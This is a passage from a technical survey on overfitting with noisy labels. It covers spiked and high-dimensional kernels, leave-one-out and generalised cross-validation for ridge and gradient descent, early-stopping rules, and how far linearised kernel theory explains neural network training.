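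Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, go beyond kernels. They measure derivatives up to order k by the average of their p-th powers, where p can be any number from 1 upwards. Kernel norms correspond to p = 2. Their theorem allows the noise level to vary with the input and covers many losses besides squared error. It applies to every interpolator whose norm is at most γ times the minimum, provided that k lies between d/p and 1.5d/p. With high probability, the excess risk is at least a constant times

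γ^(−pd/(kp−d)).

For the Laplace norm in three dimensions, the guaranteed error scales as γ^(−6), so doubling the allowed norm divides that error by 64. A much rougher interpolator could therefore still be benign.

These lower bounds rule out benign overfitting but do not determine whether the overfitting is tempered or catastrophic. For common kernels in fixed dimension, Barzilai and Shamir prove an upper bound showing that the interpolator's bias tends to zero and its variance cannot grow too quickly. They call this "nearly tempered" because the bound still allows the variance to grow. If the noise is small, the bound can guarantee low excess risk at moderate sample sizes.

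### Kernels with narrow spikes

Changing the kernel as the sample grows can make interpolation benign even in one or two dimensions. Haas and colleagues add a tall, narrow spike to an ordinary smooth kernel:

k(z, z′) = k_smooth(z, z′) + h × k_spike(z, z′),

where k_spike is 1 when z = z′ and falls rapidly to zero as they move apart. If the spikes are narrower than the gaps between training points, the kernel matrix is approximately K_smooth + hI. The coefficients are then those of ridge regression with the smooth kernel and nλ = h. At a new input, the spikes contribute almost nothing, so the prediction is nearly the ridge prediction. At a training input, the spike adds exactly the residual that ridge leaves, so the fit matches the label.

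Haas and colleagues prove that, with suitable spike heights and widths, this interpolator is consistent and can attain the best possible rate for sufficiently smooth targets, up to a factor of (log n)². The theorem requires widths slightly smaller than n^(−2/d), which is about the distance between the two closest of n random points. For 1,000 points in a unit square, this means a width below about 0.001, although neighbouring points are typically about 0.03 apart.

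This does not contradict the lower bounds, because the fit's norm in any fixed Sobolev space grows much faster than the minimum needed to interpolate. Mallinar and colleagues describe a limiting case in which the spike is infinitely narrow, so it affects the kernel only when the two inputs are identical. The fit then equals ridge regression everywhere except at the training inputs, where it jumps to the labels. Interpolation is harmless in this construction because new data will almost never coincide with the training inputs.

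Haas and colleagues carry the spikes over to neural networks by adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to the activation function. They trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points from a circle. The standard ReLU network overfitted harmfully, while the modified network interpolated the labels with nearly the lowest possible test error.

### When the input dimension grows with the sample

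Ordinary smooth kernels can produce a similar diagonal term if d grows with n. An example is the kernel exp(zᵀz′/d), with d independent input components of variance 1. For two different inputs, zᵀz′/d is close to zero, so the kernel value is approximately 1 + zᵀz′/d. For an input paired with itself, zᵀz/d is close to 1, so the kernel value is about 2.718, while the linear approximation gives only 2. The kernel matrix is therefore approximately that of linear regression with an intercept, plus 0.718 on the diagonal. Interpolating with the nonlinear kernel behaves like linear ridge regression with nλ = 0.718.

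Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar (2025), in *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices*, trace this approximation to a theorem by El Karoui for n proportional to d. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) uses a similar reduction to an effective linear predictor to study kernel gradient flow. Liang and Rakhlin showed in 2018 that the hidden penalty can make kernel interpolation generalise well in this setting. Rakhlin and Zhai explain that the result also depends on how fast the eigenvalues of the input covariance and the kernel matrix decay, so high dimension alone is not enough. In the exponential-kernel example with n = d, the effective-ridge formulas give a variance of about 0.24σ², which does not vanish as n and d grow.

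The variance does vanish if n grows as a non-integer power of d and the inputs are uniform on a sphere. If n = d^1.5, for example, the sample is large enough to determine the constant and the d linear functions, while about d²/2 quadratic functions are available to absorb noise. With d = 10,000 and a million examples, the bound of Zhou and colleagues implies that the test error of interpolation is at most about 4% higher than that of the best ridge fit.

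But neither fit can learn a quadratic target from so few examples, so if the target has a quadratic part, the excess risk stays above zero even though overfitting increases it only slightly. In fixed dimension, by contrast, the Laplace interpolator's bias vanishes but its variance does not.

It is not always clear which limit describes a real data set. Barzilai and Shamir note that, for the neural tangent kernel with inputs of high dimension d, the power-law decay begins only at eigenvalue indices far beyond a polynomial in d. A data set may be too small to reach that part of the spectrum. Mallinar and colleagues found that the Gaussian interpolator did not look catastrophic on the 60,000 digits of MNIST, which have 784 pixels each. They expect the divergence to appear only with far more examples.

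## Choosing the penalty or the stopping time from data

The best penalty or stopping time depends on the signal and the noise variance, which are unknown in practice. Training error keeps falling as regularisation weakens, so it can't guide the choice. Cross-validation uses the training set to estimate the error on new inputs. For ridge regression, a shortcut makes this possible with little extra computation, but it is inaccurate for gradient descent.

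### Leaving out one example

The simplest approach is to fit on part of the data and measure the error on the rest. This estimates the error of a fit to a smaller sample, which can be very different from the error of a fit to all n examples when p is close to n. With 1,000 examples and 800 independent features, least squares has an excess risk of about 4σ². Five-fold cross-validation fits 800 examples at a time, so every fit is at the interpolation threshold.

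Leave-one-out cross-validation removes a single example, so it barely changes the sample size. If β̂₋ⱼ is the fit without example j, the estimate is

(1/n) ∑ (y_j − x_jᵀβ̂₋ⱼ)².

Computing leave-one-out cross-validation directly takes n separate fits, but ridge regression needs only one. The fitted values of any spectral filter have the form ŷ = Sy, where S = ∑ g(s_i) u_i u_iᵀ depends only on the inputs. Statisticians call such a method a linear smoother. The diagonal entry S_jj is the leverage of example j, which is how much its fitted value changes when its label increases by one.

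Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, explain the shortcut with a thought experiment. Put example j back, but change its label to the prediction x_jᵀβ̂₋ⱼ. The coefficients β̂₋ⱼ fit this extra example perfectly, so they still minimise the ridge objective (with nλ held fixed). Applying S to the changed labels must therefore return the same prediction:

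x_jᵀβ̂₋ⱼ = ∑_{k≠j} S_jk y_k + S_jj x_jᵀβ̂₋ⱼ.

Solving for the prediction and subtracting it from y_j gives

y_j − x_jᵀβ̂₋ⱼ = (y_j − ŷ_j) / (1 − S_jj).

So each leave-one-out error is an ordinary residual, enlarged to undo the example's influence on its own fitted value.

### Generalised cross-validation

Generalised cross-validation, or GCV, replaces each leverage by the average leverage, tr(S)/n:

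GCV = (1/n)‖y − ŷ‖² / (1 − tr(S)/n)².

For least squares with p < n, tr(S) = p and the training error averages σ²(1 − p/n), so GCV averages σ²/(1 − p/n). This equals σ² + σ²p/(n − p), the large-sample formula for the error on a new noisy label.

In the derivation of the effective ridge κ, returning a held-out example to the training set divided its residual by about κ/λ, regardless of which example it was. So 1 − S_jj is close to λ/κ for every j. GCV can therefore replace the n leverages with their average, and it is approximately the training error multiplied by (κ/λ)². When a few examples have much higher leverage than the rest, GCV can be inaccurate, but the leave-one-out formula for ridge remains exact.

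Hastie and colleagues proved that both methods work for tuning ridge when n and p grow in proportion, the features are independent with equal variance, and the target has no preferred direction. The estimates converge uniformly to the true error over any fixed range of positive penalties. If the range includes the best penalty λ*, the selected penalty has the same limiting risk as λ*.

Uniform convergence matters because the penalty is chosen from the data. If the estimate is within δ of the true error at every penalty in the range, the error at the selected penalty is at most 2δ above the lowest error in the range. Later work extended the result to general covariances, fixed targets, and zero or negative penalties. Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, showed that the consistency of GCV also holds when the target has a nonlinear part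 whose variance tends to zero. The theorem requires p/n to tend to a limit other than 1, and any negative penalty must stay above the negative of the smallest non-zero sample eigenvalue by a margin.

In Shinkyu's simulations, with 100 examples and up to 4,000 equally correlated features, ridge tuned by GCV predicted about as well as ridge with the best penalty. It also clearly beat the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients. The linear part of the target had equal coefficients on all the features, which suits ridge much better than the lasso.

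### When the training error vanishes

For an exact fit, every residual is zero and every leverage is one, so both formulas give 0/0. Their limits as λ → 0 are still informative. The ridge residuals are nλ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y, and 1 − S_jj is nλ times the j-th diagonal entry of the same inverse. The factor nλ cancels, so the leave-one-out error of the minimum-norm interpolator is

(1/n) ∑ [(XXᵀ)⁻¹y]_j² / ([(XXᵀ)⁻¹]_jj)².

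The corresponding limit of GCV is

[(1/n) ∑ (u_iᵀy)²/s_i²] / [(1/n) ∑ 1/s_i]².

For independent features of unit variance and p > n, this tends to the noise variance plus the excess risk on the double descent curve. One can therefore estimate an interpolator's test error from its training labels, even though its training error is zero. Someone tuning ridge can compare an exact fit with fits at positive and negative penalties on the same scale.

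### Why GCV fails for gradient descent

Patil and colleagues proved that GCV gives the wrong risk for gradient descent at almost every stopping time, even though gradient descent, like ridge, is a linear smoother and the two have similar risk. This happens even in a correctly specified linear model with independent Gaussian features of equal variance and Gaussian noise, in the limit of small steps with n and p growing in proportion.

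One of their simulations used 3,000 examples, 6,000 features, a target of length 5 and noise variance 1. The table gives the limiting values for gradient flow in this setting, calculated from the Marchenko–Pastur law.

| Stopping time t | GCV | Actual error on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.9 | 17.0 |
| 0.8 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 27.8 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 46.7 | 14.5 |

GCV underestimates the error early in training and greatly overestimates it later. Minimising GCV would stop training at about t = 0.8, whereas the actual error is lowest just before t = 5.

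GCV fails late in gradient flow because of the shape of the residual filter ψ. GCV divides an average of ψ(s_i)²(u_iᵀy)² by the square of the average ψ(s_i). As the ridge penalty shrinks, ψ(s) becomes proportional to 1/s in every direction, so the ratio converges. Under gradient flow, ψ(s) = e^(−ts), and the weakest directions soon account for nearly all of the residual. The average of ψ(s_i)² then becomes much larger than the square of the average ψ(s_i).

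The leave-one-out shortcut also fails for gradient flow. Suppose two training examples each have a single feature equal to 1 and a label of 1. Ridge with λ = 0.5 leaves a residual of 1/3 and has leverage 1/3, so the shortcut gives 0.5, which is the true leave-one-out error. Gradient flow at t = 2 leaves a residual of 0.135 and has leverage 0.432, so the shortcut gives 0.24. The true error is 0.37 if one example is removed and the factor 1/n in the gradient stays at 1/2.

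The thought experiment fails for gradient flow because the changed label equals the leave-one-out prediction at time t but not at earlier times, so the extra example affects the coefficients throughout training. Equivalently, gradient flow minimises a penalised objective whose penalty matrix depends on X. Removing an example therefore changes the penalty, whereas the ridge penalty stays the same.

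### Leave-one-out along the training path

Leave-one-out itself remains valid if one computes it correctly. Patil and colleagues proved that the leave-one-out estimate converges to the true risk uniformly along the gradient-descent path, so the step it selects has asymptotically the same risk as the best step on the path. The theorem allows correlated features and a nonlinear target, but it requires the total training time to stay bounded as n grows, so it does not cover training to convergence.

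An exact recursion avoids n separate training runs. At every step, it sets the held-out example's label to the current leave-one-out prediction, so the example has zero residual and never affects the coefficients. When p is comparable to n, k steps of ordinary leave-one-out take on the order of n³k operations, while the recursion takes n³ + n²k + nk². For k = n, this reduces the number of operations by a factor of about n, but the recursion still requires a full spectral decomposition, which takes more computation than solving the original least-squares problem.

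Adding the 5th and 95th percentiles of the individual leave-one-out errors to a new prediction gives an interval that contains about 90% of new labels. In a simulation with 2,500 examples, 5,000 features and heavy-tailed noise that the theorem does not cover, these intervals had close to the intended coverage throughout training.

### A stopping time from the inputs and the noise level

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Early Stopping and Non-parametric Regression*, choose the stopping time without estimating the test error at all. They assume that the target's coefficient vector has length at most 1. The squared in-sample bias of gradient flow is then at most 1/(2et), because s e^(−2ts) never exceeds that value. The in-sample variance is at most (σ²/n) ∑ min(1, ts_i), which rises with t. Their rule stops just before

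(σ²/n) ∑ min(1, ts_i) > 1/(4e²t),

where t is the sum of the step sizes so far. The left side is tσ² times the square of a quantity called the local Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions of limited size can fit random noise. With 1,000 examples, σ² = 1 and eigenvalues 1/i², the rule stops at about t = 7.

For kernels with power-law eigenvalues, Raskutti and colleagues prove that this stopping rule attains the best possible worst-case rate over targets of bounded length. Replacing t with 1/λ in essentially the same criterion gives a ridge penalty with the same kind of guarantee.

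They compared the rule with two alternatives on a piecewise linear target with 10 to 300 examples, estimating σ² from the data. One alternative held out half the examples. The other used Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which adds 2σ²tr(S)/n to the training error to correct for the influence of each label on its own fitted value. With more than 50 examples, the rule had the lowest error. However, the target satisfied the rule's assumptions, which the two alternatives do not need.

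The rule uses the labels only to estimate σ². Two targets observed at the same inputs with the same noise therefore get the same stopping time, even if one lies entirely in the strongest direction and the other is spread over many weak ones. Celisse and Wahl (2020), in *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms*, regard this as a practical limitation.

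### The discrepancy principle

The discrepancy principle does respond to the labels. It stops training when the mean squared residual first falls to the noise variance σ², on the reasoning that a closer fit would be fitting noise. With the inputs fixed, the expected training error of a spectral filter is

squared in-sample bias + (σ²/n) ∑ ψ(s_i)²,

where the sum runs over all n directions of label space. Subtracting the noise term from the observed training error therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the squared bias, as Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2016), in *Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems*, point out. If the training error equals its expectation, the rule stops when

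squared bias = (σ²/n) ∑ g(s_i)(2 − g(s_i)).

For a hard cutoff, the right side equals the variance. For gradient flow, it is somewhat larger than the variance, so the rule stops a little before bias and variance balance. A fit at the balance point has at most twice the lowest error on the path.

Fluctuations in the training error are a problem for this rule. With 10,000 examples and Gaussian noise, the mean square of the noise has a standard deviation of 0.014σ², which is as large as the variance from fitting 141 directions. If the best fit uses only 20 directions, chance largely determines when the rule stops. A 1% error in the estimate of σ² has a similar effect.

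Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2017), in *Early stopping for statistical inverse problems via truncated SVD estimation*, studied a hard cutoff that adds directions one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Let D be the total number of directions. If bias and variance balance after far fewer than √D of them, no rule that uses only the coefficients so far and the size of the residual can reliably match the best cutoff, whatever its threshold. A modest amount of signal in the remaining directions changes the residual by less than the noise does. The coefficients computed so far contain no information about the later ones, so the problem is even harder without the residual.

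Their remedy is to compute about √D log D directions before applying the rule. If the rule then stops immediately, the best cutoff may be earlier, so a standard model-selection method chooses among the cutoffs already computed. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best cutoff's error, and the procedure usually avoids a full decomposition.

Smooth targets are affected most. In the earlier notation, with eigenvalues i^(−a) and smoothness r, the best fit uses about n^(1/(1+2ar)) directions, which is at least √n only if 2ar ≤ 1, or r ≤ 0.25 when a = 2. Celisse and Wahl's results for kernel methods with random inputs and known σ² are consistent with this. The standard discrepancy principle achieves the best rate for hard targets, where that rate is slow. For smoother targets, they apply the rule to smoothed residuals, which give less weight to the noise in weak directions.

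### The turning point of the risk

The discrepancy principle balances errors at the training inputs, whereas the best time for prediction depends on new inputs. Cheng's condition for that time, which equates the growth of the variance with the fall of the squared bias, has an explicit left-hand side:

dV/dt = (2σ²/n) ∑ λ_j [L_j(t) − L_j(2t)],

where V is the variance and L_j(t) is the average fraction of the signal in population direction j that remains unfitted. The fall in squared bias depends on the signal in every direction, so the condition is not yet a rule that anyone can apply to data.

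There may also be no finite optimal stopping time at a given sample size, as in Cheng's simulations where training to convergence was always best. The formulas suggested that early stopping would start to help in those simulations with more data. A method that assumes a finite optimum could therefore stop too soon on a small sample.

### Held-out labels, or none

Held-out data are the most general option because they require no formula for the fit. Zhao uses them to choose both the penalty and the stopping time for the method that combines early stopping with a negative penalty. Training once with each candidate penalty gives a fit at every stopping time, and Zhao uses the validation set to select one of these fits. If the inputs are Gaussian, the grid is fixed in advance and the validation set is large enough, the selected fit's risk is within a constant factor of the lowest risk on the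 grid.

Nikolaou proposes selecting models without held-out labels. The method trains each candidate twice, once on each half of the data, and selects the candidate whose two versions agree most on unlabelled inputs. On 15 real classification data sets with added label noise, its regret (the extra error from not choosing the best candidate) was 60% lower than that of holdout validation. It matched five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation.

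This criterion cannot tune a ridge penalty by itself, because disagreement between the two halves measures variance but not bias. As λ grows, the predictions from both halves shrink towards zero, so they agree perfectly in the limit, where both fits ignore the data. Nikolaou's comparison was between overparameterised learners, for which bias is less of a concern, and the paper reports that the criterion fails for candidates that underfit.

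Correlated label noise also undermines cross-validation. The leave-one-out argument requires the noise in y_j to be independent of the labels used to fit β̂₋ⱼ. If every example appears twice with the same noisy label, an interpolator predicts each left-out label perfectly, and its estimated error is zero. Leaving out both copies together solves that problem. Leaving out groups of examples doesn't correct for the graders who overrate long answers, because the held-out labels contain the same bias, and a fit that reproduces it gets a lower estimated error.

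## Does the linear account describe neural networks?

A neural network trained on squared error follows the linear account as long as its training Jacobian hardly changes. Very wide networks can meet this condition, and early stopping then filters label noise as it does in linear regression. In most practical networks, the Jacobian changes a lot during training, and much of their accuracy comes from that change. The linear account still predicts some of their behaviour, such as fitting correct labels before wrong ones.

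### When the Jacobian stays fixed

Let J be the training Jacobian and r = y − f the residual, meaning the labels minus the network's outputs on the n training inputs. Gradient flow on (1/2n)‖r‖² moves the weights at rate Jᵀr/n, which moves the outputs at rate JJᵀr/n. Hence

dr/dt = −JJᵀr/n.

This equation is exact for any smooth network, but J depends on the current weights. If J keeps its initial value, the solution is

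r(t) = e^(−tJJᵀ/n) r(0).

The residual along each eigenvector u_i of JJᵀ/n then shrinks by the factor e^(−ts_i), where s_i is the eigenvalue. This is the gradient flow filter again, applied to the labels minus the initial outputs.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a test for whether J will stay nearly constant. A small gradient step of size η reduces the loss by a fraction of about 2η‖J‖². It changes J by a fraction of at most about η‖r‖‖J′‖, where J′ is the derivative of J with respect to the weights. Training is lazy if the loss can fall a long way before J changes much, which holds when

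‖r‖ ‖J′‖ / ‖J‖² ≪ 1.

A model with two weights, a and w, both starting at 1, has output α(aw − 1) on a single training example with label 1. The initial output is zero, and an exact fit needs aw = 1 + 1/α. By symmetry the weights stay equal, so each ends at √(1 + 1/α), and the Jacobian α(w, a) grows by the same factor. It grows by 41% when α = 1 but by only 0.5% when α = 100. The criterion equals 1/(2α), which is 0.5 when α = 1 and 0.005 when α = 100.

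A large output scale can therefore make almost any smooth model lazy if its initial output is near zero. Width matters because of the scaling that usually comes with it. For a network with one hidden layer of m units, multiplying the summed output by 1/√m makes the criterion shrink as 1/√m. With a factor of 1/m, the criterion does not shrink, and the hidden units keep moving no matter how many there are.

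Proofs of lazy training often require impractical widths. In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026), a computer-checked theorem for two-layer networks requires 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ neurons even on small examples. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and kernel behaviour can appear at much smaller widths. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks of width 64 to 512 with gradient descent on their infinite-width kernel. Their predictions grew closer as width increased, and the wider networks' test errors approached the kernel's.

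### Why wrong labels take longer to fit

Suppose 1,000 training images fall into ten tight clusters of 100, and all the images in a cluster have the same true label, either +1 or −1. Any small change in the weights shifts the network's output by nearly the same amount for every image in a cluster, so their rows in the Jacobian are nearly identical. The Jacobian then has ten large singular values, whose directions shift the outputs of whole clusters together, and up to 990 small ones, whose directions separate the outputs of images within a cluster.

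Now flip 20 labels in each cluster, so that the average label in a +1 cluster falls to 0.6. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.001 and the initial outputs are zero, gradient flow makes these predictions in a +1 cluster:

| Time t | Image with a correct label | Image with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 470 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | −0.99 |

Gradient flow fits the cluster averages by about t = 5 and takes hundreds of times longer to fit individual labels. Until t = 470, every prediction has the correct sign, even on the 200 images with wrong labels.

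Part of the label error lies in the strong directions, because the flips lower each cluster's average label from 1 to 0.6 and gradient flow fits that lower average at once. This doesn't harm classification as long as most labels in the cluster are correct. If 60 of the 100 labels were wrong, early stopping would assign the whole cluster to the wrong class.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, turned this argument into a theorem. It covers a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. Gradient descent on squared error trains the hidden weights from a random start, while the output weights stay fixed. Ignoring constants that depend on the activation function, the conditions are:

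- The inputs have length 1 and lie within ε₀ of one of K cluster centres. Each cluster has a similar number of examples and a single true label.
- The centres are different enough that the smallest eigenvalue, Λ, of the network's kernel matrix on them is positive.
- Class labels are numbers between −1 and 1, at least δ apart, and ε₀ is at most of order δΛ²/K².
- At most a fraction δ/8 of the labels in any cluster are wrong.
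- The number of hidden units is at least of order K²‖M‖⁴/Λ⁴, where M is the matrix of centres.

After about ‖M‖²/Λ steps, with high probability, the class label nearest to the network's output is correct for every input within ε₀ of a centre, including the training inputs with wrong labels. The required width doesn't depend on the number of examples, and the wrong labels need not be random. With two classes labelled ±1, δ = 2 and the theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels. With ten equally spaced class labels, δ = 2/9 and the limit is about 3%.

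A second theorem shows why fitting the wrong labels takes longer. To give two inputs at distance ε₀ outputs that differ by δ, the hidden weights must move a distance of at least order δ/ε₀, which grows as the inputs get closer. When the clusters are tight, fitting the clean labels requires a movement of order √(K/Λ).

The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes new inputs come from the same tight clusters as the training inputs, so it doesn't explain how a network classifies an image unlike any it has seen. The argument also fails for systematic errors, such as those of the graders who overrate long answers, because these errors lie along strong directions.

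### Measurements on image networks

Li and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on 50,000 MNIST digits, after replacing some of the labels with random ones. Given enough training, the network fitted nearly all the corrupted labels. When they stopped training early, its predictions on the training images matched the true labels almost 100% of the time, even with half the labels replaced.

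They also computed the Jacobian of a network with 270,000 parameters on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles. Only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest. Under the linear account, the time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its singular value, so the other directions would take at least a hundred times as long to learn as the strongest.

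Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, measured where the labels lie. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on 9,999 photographs from three CIFAR-10 classes. With three outputs per image, the label vector has about 30,000 entries. They called the 50 strongest directions of the Jacobian the information space and the rest the nuisance space. Squaring their norm ratios gives the share of the label vector's squared length in the information space:

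| Training labels | Initial Jacobian | Jacobian after training |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 52% | 97% |
| Half wrong | 34% | 56% |

A random vector would have about 0.2% of its squared length in 50 directions, but this comparison makes the initial Jacobian look better than it is. Each label is a vector with a 1 for the image's class and 0 for the other two, so a third of the labels' squared length comes from the average label, which contains no information about any image.

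The last entry in the table is a problem for the fixed-Jacobian argument. When half the labels are wrong, the average label and the true classes together account for only about 38% of the squared length, so 50 directions chosen without reference to the label errors could contain little more than that. After training, the strong directions contained 56%, so they had adapted to the wrong labels too. Random errors lie mostly in the weak directions of the initial Jacobian, but training can change the Jacobian so that its strong directions contain more of them.

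Oymak and colleagues prove a bound on the classification error of networks with one hidden layer. Its leading term is twice the nuisance share of the label norm. For the ResNet with correct labels, this term is 1.38 with the initial Jacobian and 0.32 with the final one. The first value is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem also covers training that starts from a pretrained network, but it does not predict how the Jacobian will improve.

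The order of learning nevertheless matched the theory. With half the labels wrong, test error was lowest after about 100 passes through the data and then rose steadily because error in the nuisance space grew. The fully connected networks of Kubo and colleagues learned in the same order.

### Exact fits and early stopping as the data grow

The kernel results predict that, with noisy labels, an exact fit leaves an error that more data cannot remove, while early stopping can remove it. Mallinar and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many channels per layer, trained to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They flipped up to half of the training labels, trained until the network fitted them all, and measured the error on correctly labelled test images. The error increased with the proportion of flipped labels. As the training set grew, the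 error appeared to level off above zero.

Early stopping was also tested on networks trained to tell zeros from ones in photographs of house numbers, with the stopping time chosen by cross-validation. As the training set grew, the error of these networks approached zero even when a sizeable proportion of the labels was flipped. When the same networks were trained to fit the labels exactly, their error levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the fraction of flipped labels.

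A smaller experiment covered the whole course of training. The inputs came from a sphere, and each label was 1 plus standard normal noise, so the best prediction was 1 everywhere. A fully connected network came close to that prediction early in training. Once its training error fell below the noise variance, its test error began to rise and ended at a finite value above the optimum. The linear account predicts that the network would fit the constant before the noise, because a constant is typically the strongest direction of a kernel on a sphere.

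These results agree with the theory qualitatively but not quantitatively. In classification, the final error rate rose about one percentage point for each percentage point of flipped labels, whereas the corresponding factor for kernel regression is usually below one. Mallinar and colleagues say that theory does not explain the classification result. The image networks were not designed to train in the lazy regime, so their agreement with kernel theory does not show that they behaved as kernels.

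### How trained weights depend on the starting weights

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) uses the same name for a different matrix, the derivative of the trained weights with respect to the initial weights. In linear regression, gradient flow multiplies the initial weights by e^(−tĈ), where Ĉ is the sample covariance, and adds a term that does not depend on them. The derivative is therefore the residual filter. Its singular values, e^(−ts_i), equal 1 in directions the data do not cover and fall towards 0 in directions that training has fitted.

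Belrose and Scherlis computed this matrix for a network with one hidden layer and 4,810 weights, trained on small images of digits until its training loss was close to zero. About 3,000 of the singular values were extremely close to 1. Training left even large changes to the starting weights along these directions almost unaltered. About 750 singular values were below 1, as the linear account predicts for fitted directions.

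The largest 500 or so were above 1, some by orders of magnitude. Gradient flow on a linear model cannot produce such values, because e^(−ts) is at most 1. Training magnified small differences between starting points in these directions, which requires a loss that is not convex in the weights.

The directions with singular values near 1 resembled those along which linear regression leaves the weights unchanged. Changing the trained weights along these directions barely affected predictions for test digits, but did affect predictions for images of random noise. The directions also overlapped strongly between different random starts, and between training on true and shuffled labels. When the training images were themselves random noise, few singular values were close to 1. In a convolutional network with 61,706 weights trained on MNIST, most singular values were again close to 1. These networks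 are small, and computing the singular values for the larger one took hundreds of CPU-days.

### What a fixed Jacobian cannot learn

The strongest evidence against the linear account is that networks lose accuracy when their training is lazy. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, once in the ordinary way and once with an output scale of 10⁷, which made the training lazy.

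| Network | Lazy, training images | Lazy, test images | Ordinary, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 61.0% | 61.7% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 55.0% | 56.7% | 91.0% |

The lazy networks also did worse than a linear method on random image features, which reached 84.2%. Slow optimisation explains part of the 30-point gap. The lazy networks had enough parameters to fit every training label, but many directions of the Jacobian were so weak that gradient descent made little progress along them. Chizat and colleagues cite a linearised network with a better-conditioned architecture that reached 77.4%, so the gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by keeping the features fixed.

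A synthetic task shows that disadvantage more clearly. A network with 50 hidden units learned from 1,000 examples labelled by a network with 100 inputs and three hidden units. With small initial weights, the learning network's hidden units could turn towards the three relevant directions, and its test error was low. With large initial weights, it fitted the training labels while its hidden units barely moved, and its test error was as high as that of the linearised model. Changing the stopping time of a fixed filter cannot recover the missing directions.

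*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) likewise reports that leading networks outperform their fixed random kernels by wide margins. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, 2025) challenges the usual conclusion that hidden activations stop varying in infinitely wide lazy networks.

### Regression on the Jacobian of a pretrained network

The linear account works better if it starts from a network that has already learned useful features. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, took residual networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs and used their Jacobians as fixed features for new tasks. They compared kernel regression on these features with fine-tuning all the weights and with linear regression on the last layer's activations. The table gives test error rates.

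| Network and task | Last layer | Jacobian features | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-50 on Flowers-102 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-101 on Food-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

A linear model in the Jacobian features recovers most of the advantage of fine-tuning over the last layer, though fine-tuning still wins every time.

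Wei and colleagues then tested whether theory could predict the squared error of the kernel regressions from training data alone. Generalised cross-validation, which relies on the same effective ridge κ as the risk formulas, predicted it well. Over a wide range of sample sizes and penalties, more than 90% of its predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. Its correlation with the true error was at least 0.979 on every data set. An estimate that used the eigenvalues but assumed equal signal in every direction had correlations as low as 0.08. These tests used regression on Jacobian features, so they do not show that the formula predicts the error of a network trained by gradient descent.

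In the same analysis, the kernel eigenvalues for CIFAR-100 fell roughly as i^(−1.48) at random initialisation and i^(−1.26) after pretraining. The slower decay alone would make learning harder, because the signal could be spread over more directions, but pretraining also moved the signal into stronger directions. The signal's variance along the i-th direction fell as i^(−1.02) before pretraining and i^(−1.13) after. At these rates, doubling the sample size cuts the squared error of tuned ridge regression by about 1% with the random network and 8% with the pretrained one.

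In both cases, the fitted power laws imply a coefficient vector of effectively infinite length. Guarantees that assume a bounded length, such as the one for Raskutti and colleagues' stopping rule, are therefore of little use for these tasks.

### Other losses and large steps

Classification networks usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the outputs is the predicted probabilities minus the labels, which is nonlinear in the outputs. Even with a fixed Jacobian, the directions therefore no longer evolve separately, and no fixed filter describes the fit.

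Cross-entropy also changes the speed of learning. For one example with label 1, an initial output of zero and a constant eigenvalue s, training with squared error leaves 0.005% of the label unfitted at time 10/s. Under cross-entropy, the predicted probability is still about 10% short of 1 at that time, and the shortfall then shrinks only as 1/t. If the network can classify every training example correctly, the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow without limit. Chizat and colleagues prove that lazy training stays close to the linearised path for a fixed time under any smooth loss with a Lipschitz gradient. Their guarantee for unlimited time requires a strongly convex loss, and cross-entropy is not strongly convex.

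The order of learning can stay the same when cross-entropy replaces squared error. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and stopped early. With 30% of the labels corrupted, the losses on clean and corrupted examples formed nearly separate groups. With 50% corrupted, the groups overlapped more.

The linear account also fails when steps are large. In a linear model, gradient descent diverges if the step size η exceeds 2/s₁. Cohen and colleagues (2021), cited by Belrose and Scherlis, found that networks typically train at the edge of stability, where the largest curvature of the loss is close to 2/η. At that limit, a linear model's error in its strongest direction would change sign at every step without shrinking, so the model would never converge. Networks can still make progress because their curvature changes as they train, which gradient flow with a fixed Jacobian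 leaves out.
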